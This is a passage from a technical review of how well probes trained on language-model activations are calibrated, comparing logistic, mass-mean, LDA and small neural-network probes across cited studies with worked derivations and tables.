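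Let θ be the angle between ŵ and w*, measured in a way that allows for correlated features, and let u be the probe's logit without its offset, divided by its standard deviation. As in Bai and colleagues' formula for overconfidence, the calibrated score averages over the part of the true logit that the probe misses, with Z again standard normal:

score = E[ σ( cos θ · u + sin θ · Z ) ]

Li and Sur prove that this has the lowest expected Brier score and expected log loss among all functions of the probe's logit. The angle θ is unknown in practice, but they give a way to estimate it.

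If σ is a probit function, the average has the same form as Platt scaling with a probit curve, with

β = cos θ / ( s · √(1 + a² sin² θ) )

where s is the standard deviation of the logits and a is the steepness of the probit curve. As the held-out set grows, the fitted values of α and β converge to the optimal ones. A logistic function is close to a probit one with a ≈ 0.63, so the result holds approximately for ordinary Platt scaling.

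The length of ŵ cancels out, so two penalties that gave the same direction would give the same corrected scores. The scores still depend on the direction. For a statement two standard deviations along ŵ, the corrected score is about 0.88 if the direction is perfect, 0.71 if it is 60 degrees off, and 0.50 if it is 90 degrees off.

In a simulation by Li and Sur with 1,000 training examples in 2,000 dimensions, Platt scaling approached the optimal curve as the held-out set grew. The medical probes have more dimensions per statement, and their calibration set has only 100 statements. The theorem also assumes that the calibration data and the new data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover changes in style.

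### Building calibration into training

Platt scaling reduced mean ECE by 60%, which Mishra and colleagues see as support for building calibration into a probe's design. The result could equally support leaving the training alone and rescaling the scores afterwards.

Their example of the built-in approach is PING, which Berkowitz, Kivelson and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs*. PING trains small probes on a frozen language model's activations to answer multiple-choice questions. On data sets that include MedMCQA and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of the model's own generated answers and reduced ECE by up to 96%. This figure is not comparable to the 60% from Platt scaling, because it is a best case and its baseline appears to be the generated answers rather than an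 ordinary logistic probe.

Mishra and colleagues describe PING as trained jointly for prediction and calibration, but the documentation for Tatonetti Lab's released software, *Pingkit*, lists no separate calibration term. The default loss is cross-entropy, which is log loss when there are two classes, so it rewards both calibration and accuracy, as in logistic regression. *Pingkit* regularizes the probe with random dropout of units during training, a limit on the network's width, and early stopping after ten epochs without improvement. The width limit constrains the probe little when the activation vectors are large. With 4,096 inputs and 5,000 training examples, the minimum width of 16 units applies, and the first layer alone still has about 65,000 weights.

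By default, the software stops according to AUROC, but the worked example in the documentation uses validation loss, which also depends on sharpness.

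## Mass-mean and linear discriminant probes

A formula gives the weights of mass-mean and LDA probes directly, so these probes have no penalty, learning rate or stopping rule. Their confidence depends instead on the scale of the activations and on how accurately the training set determines the class means and, for LDA, the covariance.

### The two formulas

Marks and Tegmark centre the activations by subtracting their overall mean, and they use no offset. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the true and false statements, both probes start from

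θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The mass-mean probe uses θ itself as its weight vector:

score = σ(θ·x)

The LDA probe uses Σ⁻¹θ:

score = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. To estimate it, one takes each training activation's deviation from its class mean, then averages the products of these deviations for every pair of features. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which statements of the same class differ a lot.

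Marks and Tegmark also describe LDA as a mass-mean probe on whitened activations. Whitening multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2), so that within each class the features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.

They use the LDA formula for held-out statements from the dataset the probe was trained on, and the mass-mean formula for every other dataset. They report accuracy, which depends only on whether a score is above or below 0.5, so their results don't show how much this switch changes the scores.

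### The argument against the maximum-margin direction

Suppose a language model represents truth along one direction and a feature that varies independently of truth along another, and the two directions aren't perpendicular. On separable data, logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin separator, which Marks and Tegmark expect to tilt away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. The difference between the mean activations of true and false statements doesn't tilt, because the other feature is equally common in both groups and cancels out.

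In an example with two Gaussian classes, true statements have mean (2, 0) and false ones have mean (−2, 0). Within each class, both features have variance 4 and their covariance is 3, so statements vary most along the diagonal, at 45 degrees to the truth direction. The mass-mean vector is θ = (4, 0), and the LDA vector is (2.29, −1.71), which is tilted 37 degrees from θ. The tilt raises accuracy on new statements from 84% with mass-mean to 93% with LDA.

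The tilt helps on new statements from the same distribution, so Marks and Tegmark use LDA for those. But they argue that a tilted vector is a poor guess at how the model represents truth.

They tested this by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracting it for true ones, and measuring how far the model's answer moved. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence as it labels true statements. For probes trained on statements about cities, the effect on false statements in LLaMA-2-13B was 0.77 with the mass-mean direction and 0.13 with the logistic one. In LLaMA-2-70B, the effects were 0.58 and 0.55, respectively. Across all the probes trained on true and false statements, the mass-mean direction had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons.

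Part of this advantage may come from the size of the shift. Marks and Tegmark made each shift just long enough to give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. If a probe's direction is at an angle α to the mass-mean direction θ, the shift has length ‖θ‖ cos α, which is largest for the mass-mean probe. A strong causal effect doesn't imply a good classifier. Mass-mean directions trained on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in LLaMA-2-13B, although such probes classified true and false statements poorly. Marks and Tegmark don't explain this.

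The causal test, like accuracy, doesn't depend on the length of w, because the rule that sets the size of the shift cancels that length out. Marks and Tegmark didn't measure calibration, and they introduced σ(θ·x) only as a reasonable first attempt at turning θ into a probe.

### Calibration with Gaussian classes

Assume that activations are Gaussian within each class, with the same covariance Σ in both, and that true and false statements are equally common. The log-odds that a statement is true are then the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

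ln( P(true | x) / P(false | x) ) = ½(x − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁻) − ½(x − μ⁺)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁺)

The quadratic terms in x cancel because both classes have the same Σ, which leaves θᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m), where m is the midpoint between the class means. Centring moves m to 0, so the LDA probe's logit equals the true log-odds, and the probe is calibrated with a slope of 1.

Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited Gaussian data, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA. Their theorem fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, so it doesn't cover the confidence of the probe's scores.

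If the classes aren't equally common, centring puts the zero point closer to the mean of the larger class. Let π be the share of true statements, and let Δ² = θᵀΣ⁻¹θ be the squared separation of the classes. Every LDA logit is then too low by

ln( π / (1 − π) ) + (π − ½)Δ²

With 60% true statements and Δ² = 4, the log-odds are too low by 0.81, so a score of 0.50 should be 0.69. The slope is still 1, so adding 0.81 to the log-odds corrects the error.

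For the mass-mean probe, let u be the unit vector along θ, and let v = uᵀΣu be the within-class variance along it. The position of a statement along u is t = u·x. True statements have a mean position of ‖θ‖/2 and false ones of −‖θ‖/2, both with variance v. The log-odds given t are therefore ‖θ‖t/v, while the probe's logit is ‖θ‖t. Hence

calibration slope = 1/v

The probe is overconfident if the variance of statements within a class along u is greater than 1, the value implicit in the formula. The separation between the classes, ‖θ‖, doesn't by itself make the probe overconfident, because it cancels.

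In the two-dimensional example, v is 4 and the slope is 0.25. A score of 0.98 corresponds to a logit of 3.89. Dividing by 4 gives a logit of 0.97, so the calibrated score is 0.73. An average true statement gets a logit of 8 and a score of 0.9997, but only 88% of statements with that score are true. With v = 0.25, the probe is underconfident instead, and 98% of the statements it scores 0.73 are true.

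### What rescaling the activations does

Multiplying every activation by c also multiplies θ by c, so the mass-mean logit θ·x grows by a factor of c². The variance v also grows by a factor of c², and the slope shrinks by the same factor. The LDA logit doesn't change, because Σ⁻¹ shrinks by a factor of c² and cancels the growth of θ and x.

Penalized logistic regression is far less sensitive to the scale of the activations than the mass-mean probe. In the earlier two-point example with λ = 1, moving the points from ±1 to ±10 raises the true statement's logit from 0.40 to 3.36 with logistic regression and from 2 to 200 with the mass-mean probe.

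Ordinary preprocessing can cause changes of this size. With 4,096 features, mass-mean logits are about 4,096 times as large on standardised activations as on activations scaled to length 1, if the relative variances of the features are the same in both cases. Switching from length-1 scaling to standardisation would then raise a logit of 0.001 to about 4.1, and the score from about 0.500 to 0.98.

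Standardising doesn't make v equal to 1 either. It gives each feature a variance of 1, but correlated features can combine to produce a much larger variance along θ. If 5% of the total variance lay within the classes along θ, v would be about 205, and nearly every score would be close to 0 or 1 whether or not the probe ranked well.

Some researchers divide θ by its length. The logits are then distances along u, so rescaling the activations by c multiplies the logits by c instead of c². The slope is ‖θ‖/v, which equals 1 in the two-dimensional example but not in general.

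The scale can also change with the prompt. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the activations of four language models just before they produced a true or a false completion, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Adding the passage generally increased the distance between the true and false activations, most clearly in the middle layers. In the last layer, the distance grew on seven of eight datasets for Llama-3.1-8B, but results for the other models were mixed.

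For a mass-mean probe trained without such passages, the effect on calibration depends on whether the variance within each class also changes. If the separation along θ grows by 20% and the variance stays the same, the slope rises by 20%. If all distances along θ grow by 20%, the variance grows by 44% and the slope falls by 17%. Adarsh and colleagues measured differences for individual statements, not the variance within each class, so their results don't show which case applies.

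### Estimating the covariance from too few statements

LDA is calibrated in the Gaussian case if θ and Σ are known. In practice one has to estimate both, and Σ has about d²/2 separate entries, or 8.4 million for 4,096 features.

A within-class covariance matrix estimated from N statements has variance in at most N − 2 directions, because estimating the two class means removes two degrees of freedom. If the activation dimension d is larger than N − 2, the matrix is singular, and the LDA formula, which uses its inverse, cannot be applied as written. This is the case for one of Marks and Tegmark's larger sets of template statements, where they train on 80% of 1,980 comparisons between numbers and LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions.

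With more statements than dimensions the inverse exists, but it makes the classes look farther apart than they are. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of true and false statements and D² the squared separation computed from the estimates. For Gaussian classes, its average over training sets is

E[D²] = (N − 2)/(N − d − 3) · ( Δ² + d/N₁ + d/N₀ )

The terms d/N₁ and d/N₀ come from errors in the two estimated means. Each error has a random direction, and its squared length, measured relative to Σ, averages d divided by the number of statements used to estimate that mean. The fraction in front comes from error in the estimated covariance. Chance makes some estimated variances too small and others too large, and inverting them exaggerates the effect of the small ones more than it reduces the effect of the large ones. For Gaussian data, the estimated means and covariance are independent, so the two effects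 multiply. The formula requires N to be larger than d + 3.

With 4,096 dimensions, 10,000 balanced statements and a true Δ² of 4, the average D² is 9.6. The accuracy estimated from the training set is then about 94%, but this probe reaches only about 74%. The best possible accuracy is 84%.

Its calibration slope on new statements follows from the same kind of calculation. Writing r for d/N, for balanced classes and large d and N,

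slope ≈ (1 − r)² · Δ² / (Δ² + 4r)

The mass-mean probe suffers only from the errors in the means. If the features are independent with a variance of 1, so that v = 1 and mass-mean is the right formula, its slope is Δ²/(Δ² + 4r). With 4,096 such features and Δ² = 4:

| Training statements | LDA accuracy | LDA slope | Mass-mean accuracy | Mass-mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 0.02 | 77% | 0.55 |
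| 10,000 | 74% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 79% | 0.52 | 82% | 0.83 |
| 100,000 | 83% | 0.88 | 84% | 0.96 |
| unlimited | 84% | 1 | 84% | 1 |

The table favours mass-mean, since real features are correlated and LDA can use the correlations. But the LDA columns would be the same for any covariance Σ, because LDA's estimates adapt to any linear change of the features. LDA on several thousand statements is therefore badly overconfident even when its assumptions hold exactly. With 5,000 statements, it returns finite weights where the loss of an unpenalized logistic probe would have no minimum, but the weight vector is about 50 times too long.

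### Pseudo-inverse and shrinkage

When there are fewer statements than dimensions, a common substitute for Σ⁻¹ is the pseudo-inverse. It inverts the variances along directions in which the training statements vary and gives zero weight to all other directions.

With 800 statements and the table's 4,096 independent features, the corresponding approximation for d > N gives a slope of 0.54 and an accuracy of 56%. If the classes are farther apart, with Δ² = 16, the slope is 1.45 and the accuracy 70%, so the probe is now underconfident. Adding statements can make calibration worse, because as N approaches d, the smallest nonzero variances approach zero and their inverses become very large. At 4,000 statements and Δ² = 4, the slope is below 0.001.

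Shrinkage instead mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_a = (1 − a)Σ̂ + a·s̄·I

Here s̄ is the average variance over all features, and a lies between 0 and 1. Every positive a makes the matrix invertible. At a = 1, the weight vector is θ/s̄, which is the mass-mean direction with a different length. Rescaling all activations changes ordinary mass-mean logits but not these, because dividing by s̄ cancels the change in scale.

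The two-dimensional example shows how these choices affect the scale when the covariance is known exactly:

| Weight vector | Accuracy | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 84% | 0.25 |
| LDA | 93% | 1 |
| Shrinkage with a = 0.5 | 91% | 1.49 |
| Shrinkage with a = 1 | 84% | 1 |
| Pseudo-inverse that drops the low-variance direction | 70% | 1 |

Dropping a direction reduces accuracy but not calibration, because the probe still uses the correct variances for the directions it keeps. Half shrinkage makes the probe underconfident because it overestimates the variance along the low-variance direction. Full shrinkage gives a slope of 1 only because the average variance here equals the variance along θ.

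When the covariance is estimated, the shortening from shrinkage counteracts the overconfidence shown in the larger table. The value of a that ranks statements best may not give a slope of 1, so one still has to check the slope on held-out data, as with λ.

### Unequal covariances and non-Gaussian activations

If activations vary by different amounts for true and false statements, the quadratic terms in the log-odds don't cancel, and no linear probe can match the log-odds.

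When true and false statements have different variances, an LDA probe can be overconfident at one end and underconfident at the other. For example, if a single feature has mean 1 and variance 1 for true statements, and mean −1 and variance 4 for false ones, LDA uses the average variance of 2.5, so its logit at position t is 0.8t. At t = 3 the score is 0.92, but only 67% of statements there are true, because the false ones are spread widely enough to be relatively common that far out. At t = −3 the score is 0.08, but only about 1 statement in 900 is true. Beyond t = 1.67, the chance that a statement is true falls as the score rises, which neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can correct.

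Activations can also fail to be Gaussian because a training set mixes different kinds of statements. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separate into true and false along opposite directions. When a training set contains equal numbers of both, these differences cancel in θ, leaving only what the two kinds have in common. This makes the weight vector shorter and moves the scores towards 0.5.

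The cancellation may also explain a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark, because a shorter θ produces a smaller shift in the activations. Adding the "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but the causal effect of the mass-mean direction on false statements in LLaMA-2-13B fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built statements that are neither true nor false because they describe invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. They found that a binary mean-difference probe often placed these statements well inside the regions for confidently true or confidently false. This can happen because the logit θ·x need not be near 0 for an unfamiliar activation. A calibration slope can't reveal the problem if it is measured only on true and false statements.

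### Ranking compared with logistic regression

Marks and Tegmark found mass-mean probes about as accurate as logistic regression on LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, but less accurate on the 7B model. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* also found that the two performed similarly overall. In its comparison by model and writing style, the mean AUROC was 0.724 for mass-mean and 0.721 for logistic regression.

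These averages use the 200 held-out statements for textbook prose but all 1,000 statements for each of the other three styles, and most of those 1,000 are about facts that the probe had seen in textbook form. The averages also don't show that the better probe varied by style. On textbook prose, logistic regression averaged 0.776 and mass-mean 0.754. On clinical notes, mass-mean was better for all four models, by 0.070 on average when tested only on held-out facts.

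The L2 penalty was probably too weak to prevent the logistic probe from fitting details of the training set. Mishra and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty makes the probe rely too much on textbook prose, but algebraically, a stronger penalty turns the logistic direction towards the mass-mean one.

The study scales the mass-mean direction to length 1 and puts the boundary midway between the projected class means. Under the Gaussian assumptions, the slope would then be ‖θ‖/v, but the study reports only ranking results for this probe.

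### Recalibrating before reading scores as beliefs

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to the common practice of passing the output of mean-difference probes and support vector machines (SVMs) through a logistic function. An SVM is a linear classifier trained to keep examples at least a set margin from its boundary. Both methods return distances from a hyperplane, and mapping a distance to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't by itself make it a calibrated probability. By the derivation above, the logistic function gives calibrated probabilities for a mass-mean probe only if v is 1.

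*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (September 2026) measures how often a model's support for a claim stays above a threshold when the prompt first presents another claim that the model doesn't reject. This measure depends on the actual probabilities, not just their ranking, because a different share could fall above the threshold if all the scores were too extreme or not extreme enough.

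The study applies three kinds of probe to 12 language models to sort statements into true, false and neither. Its main probe, sAwMIL, comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad and uses multiple-instance learning, which treats a statement as a bag of token activations, only a few of which carry the signal. The probe selects the most informative tokens, trains an SVM on them, and scores a new statement by its highest-scoring token. The other two are an SVM and a mass-mean probe on the last token. For each class, the mass-mean probe takes the difference between the class mean and the mean of all other statements, scaled to length 1.

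Each probe thus returns three raw scores, r. A logistic regression fitted to between 1,327 and 1,628 held-out statements converts them into probabilities:

P(class k) ∝ exp( β_k·r + b_k )

This is Platt scaling for three classes. Each β_k contains a weight for every score, so the correction can combine the three scores. It has 12 parameters. The study fits a separate correction for each probe and picks the layer with the lowest log loss after correction. The correction has its own L2 penalty (C = 1). If a mass-mean probe's raw scores differ by only a few hundredths, the correction needs large weights, and the penalty could leave the probabilities too close to the base rates.

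After recalibration, the SVM largely reproduced the results of sAwMIL, but the mass-mean probe matched them less well. Its stability scores differed less between subject areas and were more weakly related to how firmly the models held to an answer when challenged. Its probabilities also needed larger adjustments to become consistent with one another. The study attributes this to the three-class setting, where the composition of the other classes affects each mean difference and can produce a poor direction, which recalibration can't correct.

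The study cautions that calibrated scores need not be the model's own degrees of belief. One reason is that the labels used for calibration record whether claims are true, not how strongly the model believes them. Suppose a model is certain of the locations of a thousand cities, and equally so for each, but is wrong about a hundred of them. A probe that detected this certainty perfectly would, after calibration, give each of the model's claims a score of 0.9. That is the right score for deciding whether to trust a claim, but it understates how certain the model is.

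## Small neural-network probes compared with linear ones

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. A small neural network computes many such sums and combines them. With one hidden layer,

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

z = w₂·h + b₂

Each row of the matrix W₁ is the weight vector of one hidden unit, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The score is σ(z), as before. A second hidden layer applies the same step to h before the final sum.

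Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced small neural networks as truth probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Their network had hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and classified statements as true or false from a language model's activations. For activations of 4,096 numbers, such a network has about 1.1 million parameters, while a linear probe has 4,097.

### Why a network can become sharper

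In a network without offsets, the logit grows with the product of the layers' weights. Making every weight 20% larger raises the logits by 20% in a linear probe, 44% in a network with one hidden layer, and 73% in a network with two hidden layers.

A network can also separate training sets that no hyperplane can. Take the corners of a square, with true statements at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The best that logistic regression can do is w = 0, which gives every statement a score of 0.5. Two hidden units are enough to compute |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. The logit

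z = k(|x₁ + x₂| − 1)

is then k for the true statements and −k for the false ones, and the training loss falls for as long as k grows. If new statements follow the same pattern, the network's confidence is justified. If the pattern is an accident of these four statements, the network is confidently wrong about half the time, while the linear probe stays at 0.5.

A network with as many hidden units as training statements can fit any set of labels, provided the statements' activations are distinct. Its loss can therefore have no minimum even when a linear probe's loss has one.

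*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result of Soudry and colleagues to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the logit by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks with L layers of weights satisfy this if they have no offsets after the first layer. The result also requires a loss with an exponential tail, such as log loss, and training must already have brought the average loss below (ln 2)/n, which ensures that the network classifies all n training examples correctly.

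From then on, the loss tends to 0 and the weights grow without limit. The normalised margin is the smallest signed logit divided by the L-th power of the weights' length, and a smoothed version of it never decreases. Lyu and Li prove this for ReLU networks under gradient flow. Their proof for ordinary gradient descent requires small steps and a smooth network, which excludes ReLU. They show that the weights approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest possible margin, but not that the network reaches that margin.

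In a neural-network probe with L layers, the length of the weights grows like (ln t)^(1/L) over training time t. A deeper probe multiplies more layers together, but the weights in each layer grow more slowly, so the logit grows roughly like ln t whatever the depth.

The earlier example with one true statement at x = 1 and one false statement at x = −1 shows how this works out. Let the network have two hidden units without offsets, one active at each point. Each unit has an input weight v and an output weight a of equal size, so the signed logit is m = av. Under gradient flow,

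dm/dt = m / (1 + e^m)

For the linear probe, the numerator is 1 instead of m. The network's logit therefore grows more slowly below 1 and faster above it. If both weights start at 0.1, and the sign of x again matches the label for 84% of new statements, the results are:

| Training time t | Linear logit | Network logit | Linear calibration slope | Network calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
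| 10 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

At t = 10 the network is underconfident and the linear probe is overconfident, but by t = 100 the network's scores are more extreme than the linear probe's. The stopping time can therefore determine which probe looks better calibrated, even when both rank statements identically. When the network overtakes the linear probe in confidence depends on the starting weights, and a wide network with larger random weights would learn faster at first.

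### An L2 penalty works differently on a network

In a linear probe, a logit of m at x = 1 incurs a penalty of (λ/2)m². In the network, the penalty for each hidden unit is (λ/2)(a² + v²), which is smallest when both weights equal √m. This minimum is λm per hidden unit, or 2λm for the two. As m grows, the penalty rises at a constant rate of 2λ in the network but at an increasing rate of λm in the linear probe. The two rates are equal at m = 2.

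At the minimum, the network gives the true training statement a score of 1 − 2λ if λ is below 0.25, and 0.5 otherwise.

| λ | Linear score at x = 1 | Network score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

The same λ can therefore make a network more or less sharp than a linear probe. Multiplying the activations by 10 weakens the penalty on this network by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for the linear probe.

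In practice, the two kinds of probe rarely have the same λ. With 600 training examples, scikit-learn's default for logistic regression gives λ = 0.0017. Its default for neural networks is 0.0001, which the software divides by the number of examples in a training batch, normally 200, to give λ = 0.0000005. This penalty is about 3,300 times weaker, so anyone who compares the two probes at default settings is comparing a penalized linear probe with a network with practically no penalty.

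### Kale's comparison of four kinds of probe

The largest differences in calibration come from Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. Kale trained correctness probes on activations from five open-weight language models, with 600 training and 400 test examples in each of three domains: factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. One set of probes read an activation from before the model answered, and another read one from after the answer, when a prompt asked the model how likely it was to be right. For the probes read after answering, the mean ECE over the five models was:

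| Probe | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| Network, one layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Network, two layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

The ranking was much the same when the probes were applied before the model answered, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.156 to 0.275 for logistic regression and 0.354 to 0.461 for the networks. Adding a second layer to the networks made calibration worse on factual recall but slightly better on logic, so calibration error doesn't simply grow with depth.

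Kale attributes the networks' results to overfitting on small training sets and concludes that information about correctness is largely linear in the activations. The comparison reports only ECE, so it doesn't establish this linearity. A network could rank answers better than a linear probe and still have a much higher ECE.

ECE also doesn't show whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident, but its size narrows the possibilities, as it did for the medical probes. The one-layer network had an ECE of 0.481 in mathematics. Underconfidence alone could produce an error that large only if the network's accuracy were at least 98%, which is implausible given that Kale's linear probes had a mean AUROC of only 0.668 in that domain. Underconfidence therefore can't account for most of the error.

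Sharpness alone can't account for all of the networks' ECE. If a probe is overconfident at every score level, its ECE can't exceed its error rate. In the paper's main experiment, the linear probes read after the model answered had AUROCs of 0.756, 0.722 and 0.668. If the logits are Gaussian and the classes balanced, these correspond to accuracies of about 69%, 66% and 62%. A network with the same accuracies that gave only scores of 0 or 1 would have ECEs of about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.38. Both networks had higher ECEs than these in every domain.

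The networks therefore probably classified answers less accurately than the linear probes, as well as being too confident. Another possibility is that their scores were systematically too high or too low, and one result points towards such a fault. Kale also trained networks on activations from before the answer to reproduce the scores of the probe read after it. In mathematics, the two-layer network had an ECE of 0.542, and overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above 0.5 in a probe that classifies better than chance.

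Linear probes also differ from one another in calibration. Ridge regression's ECE after answering was 0.11 to 0.12 higher than logistic regression's, and its scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. When the targets were another probe's scores instead of labels, however, ridge regression had the lower ECE in all three domains (0.121 to 0.250, compared with 0.183 to 0.297). Scikit-learn's logistic regression accepts only class labels, so using it here would have required rounding those scores to 0 or 1, which discards the uncertainty they contain.

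### A network with the lower raw ECE

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a much smaller difference in the opposite direction. To decide whether to trust a language model's answer or a human's on each question, they trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to estimate how likely its answer was to be right. The probes took as input the middle-layer activation at the last token of the answer. The neural-network probe had two hidden layers, with 256 and 64 ReLU units.

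| Probe | Raw ECE | Raw Brier score | ECE after Platt scaling | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.141 | 0.198 | 0.072 | 0.184 |
| Network | 0.125 | 0.202 | 0.039 | 0.196 |

The network has the lower ECE and the linear probe has the lower Brier score, both before and after recalibration. This is possible because the Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. Platt scaling, which changes only the calibration part, lowered the linear probe's Brier score by 0.014 and the network's by 0.006, so the linear probe had more correctable calibration error. Removing much of that error widened the linear probe's advantage in Brier score from 0.004 to 0.012, which suggests that its direction carried more information about correctness than the network's output did.

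The raw difference in ECE between the two probes, 0.016, may be noise. On a test set of about 500 items, roughly the size Shi and colleagues used for another confidence estimator, chance alone moves the gap between a probe's average confidence and its accuracy by about 0.02.

The network's ECE of 0.039 after Platt scaling may also understate its error on individual datasets. Shi and colleagues studied confidence signals based on other models' outputs and fitted one correction to several datasets together. This lowered the ECE over all the datasets combined to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Errors in opposite directions on different datasets can cancel in the pooled figure, and this could also happen with the probes.

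The network's recalibrated scores were of little use for some decisions. A rule that chose the human or the model, whichever was more confident, picked the human on every question in two datasets, because the network's score for the model's answer was always lower than the human's confidence. This happened despite a low ECE, because calibrated scores can still vary too little to distinguish between questions.

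### Two studies in which the network made little difference

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* found no difference between two-layer networks and linear probes in preliminary experiments on three language models and seven datasets. It reports this in a single remark, without figures or settings for the networks. It is unclear whether the remark refers to the study's main measure, a Brier score, which would respond to both ranking and sharpness.

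The training targets in that study would have limited how confident either kind of probe became. Each target is the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that are correct, rather than a right-or-wrong label for one answer. If that share is 0.7, the log loss for the question is lowest at a score of 0.7, and raising the logit past that point increases the loss. Once a network fits such a target exactly, larger weights can't reduce the loss further. The targets limit confidence less on questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, which are common in easy datasets.

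The study also tuned its linear probes on validation data, trying 13 learning rates, three values of weight decay and between 100 and 1,000 epochs. It chose a weight decay of 0.01 and the shortest training time for all three models. If it tuned its neural networks in a similar way, the tuning could have removed much of the overconfidence they would have shown with default settings.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, an L2 penalty and early stopping on 10% of the training statements. They found no meaningful gain over logistic regression and reported calibration only for the logistic probe.

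Even a small gain in AUROC would justify somewhat sharper scores. For example, by the earlier formula for Gaussian logits, raising AUROC from 0.75 to 0.78 increases the calibration slope by 14% if the spread of the logits stays the same. A network with the higher AUROC would therefore have the same slope as the linear probe if its logits were 14% more spread out. If they were twice as spread out, its slope would be about 43% lower than the linear probe's.

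Early stopping might not have prevented such a difference. The description of the network matches scikit-learn's early-stopping option, which by default holds out 10% of the training data and stops training when accuracy on that data no longer improves. If Mishra and colleagues used it, the decision to stop depended on accuracy on only 80 statements, and accuracy ignores how far each score lies from 0.5.

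### What could explain the disagreement

Small training sets, the obvious explanation for Kale's results, are probably not enough to account for them. The medical study used 800 statements, and the smallest training set in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* had 348 questions. Neither reports that networks ranked answers much worse than linear probes, but neither gives figures that rule out poor calibration.

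Kale's linear probes provide a better test. Trained on only 25 examples and read before the answer, they had a mean ECE of about 0.30 over the five models and three domains. The neural-network probes read at the same point had 24 times as many training examples but a higher mean ECE of 0.42. Twenty-five examples span at most 24 principal components, so a hyperplane can almost always separate them. The linear probes could therefore have fitted their training sets perfectly, but C = 1 with 25 examples gives λ = 0.04, a fairly strong penalty. This suggests that separability does less harm when a penalty limits the logits.

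Reducing the activations to principal components may have widened the gap between the two kinds of probe. Kale's standard procedure keeps 128 components, which with 600 examples gives 0.21 dimensions per example. That is well below the separability threshold of about 0.33 that Candès and Sur's formula gives even for a strong signal. A hyperplane therefore probably couldn't separate the training set, and the logistic regression loss would have had a minimum at finite weights even without a penalty. A network with 100 hidden units has about 13,000 weights on the same 128 components and could probably fit every label. On full activations with thousands of dimensions, as in the medical study, both kinds of probe can separate the training set, so the network loses this advantage.

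The networks were most likely overconfident because they were trained with little or no penalty and without early stopping. Kale describes the training conditions as identical, but doesn't give the networks' width, penalty or stopping rule. With scikit-learn's defaults, the networks would have had almost no penalty, and training would have ended only when the training loss stopped improving or after 200 epochs. Scores close to 0 and 1 would then be expected. Overfitting the direction, or the equivalent in a network, would explain why the ECEs are higher than sharpness alone could produce.

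Shi and colleagues don't report their probes' training-set size, penalty or stopping rule, so none of this can be checked for their results. Their network has more layers and probably far more weights than the medical one, but its raw ECE is close to that of the linear probe. This is evidence that networks aren't inherently badly calibrated. The example with two training points shows that a network can even be less sharp than a linear probe trained for the same time, if training stops early enough.

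Separating these causes would require training both kinds of probe on the same activations, with and without the reduction to 128 components, and choosing the penalty and stopping time for each by validation log loss. Reporting AUROC and the calibration slope alongside ECE would then show whether a network's errors come from how it ranks statements or from the scale of its scores.

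## Correctness probes whose raw scores were close to calibrated

Several groups trained correctness probes whose scores, without recalibration, were on average within a few hundredths of the observed frequencies.

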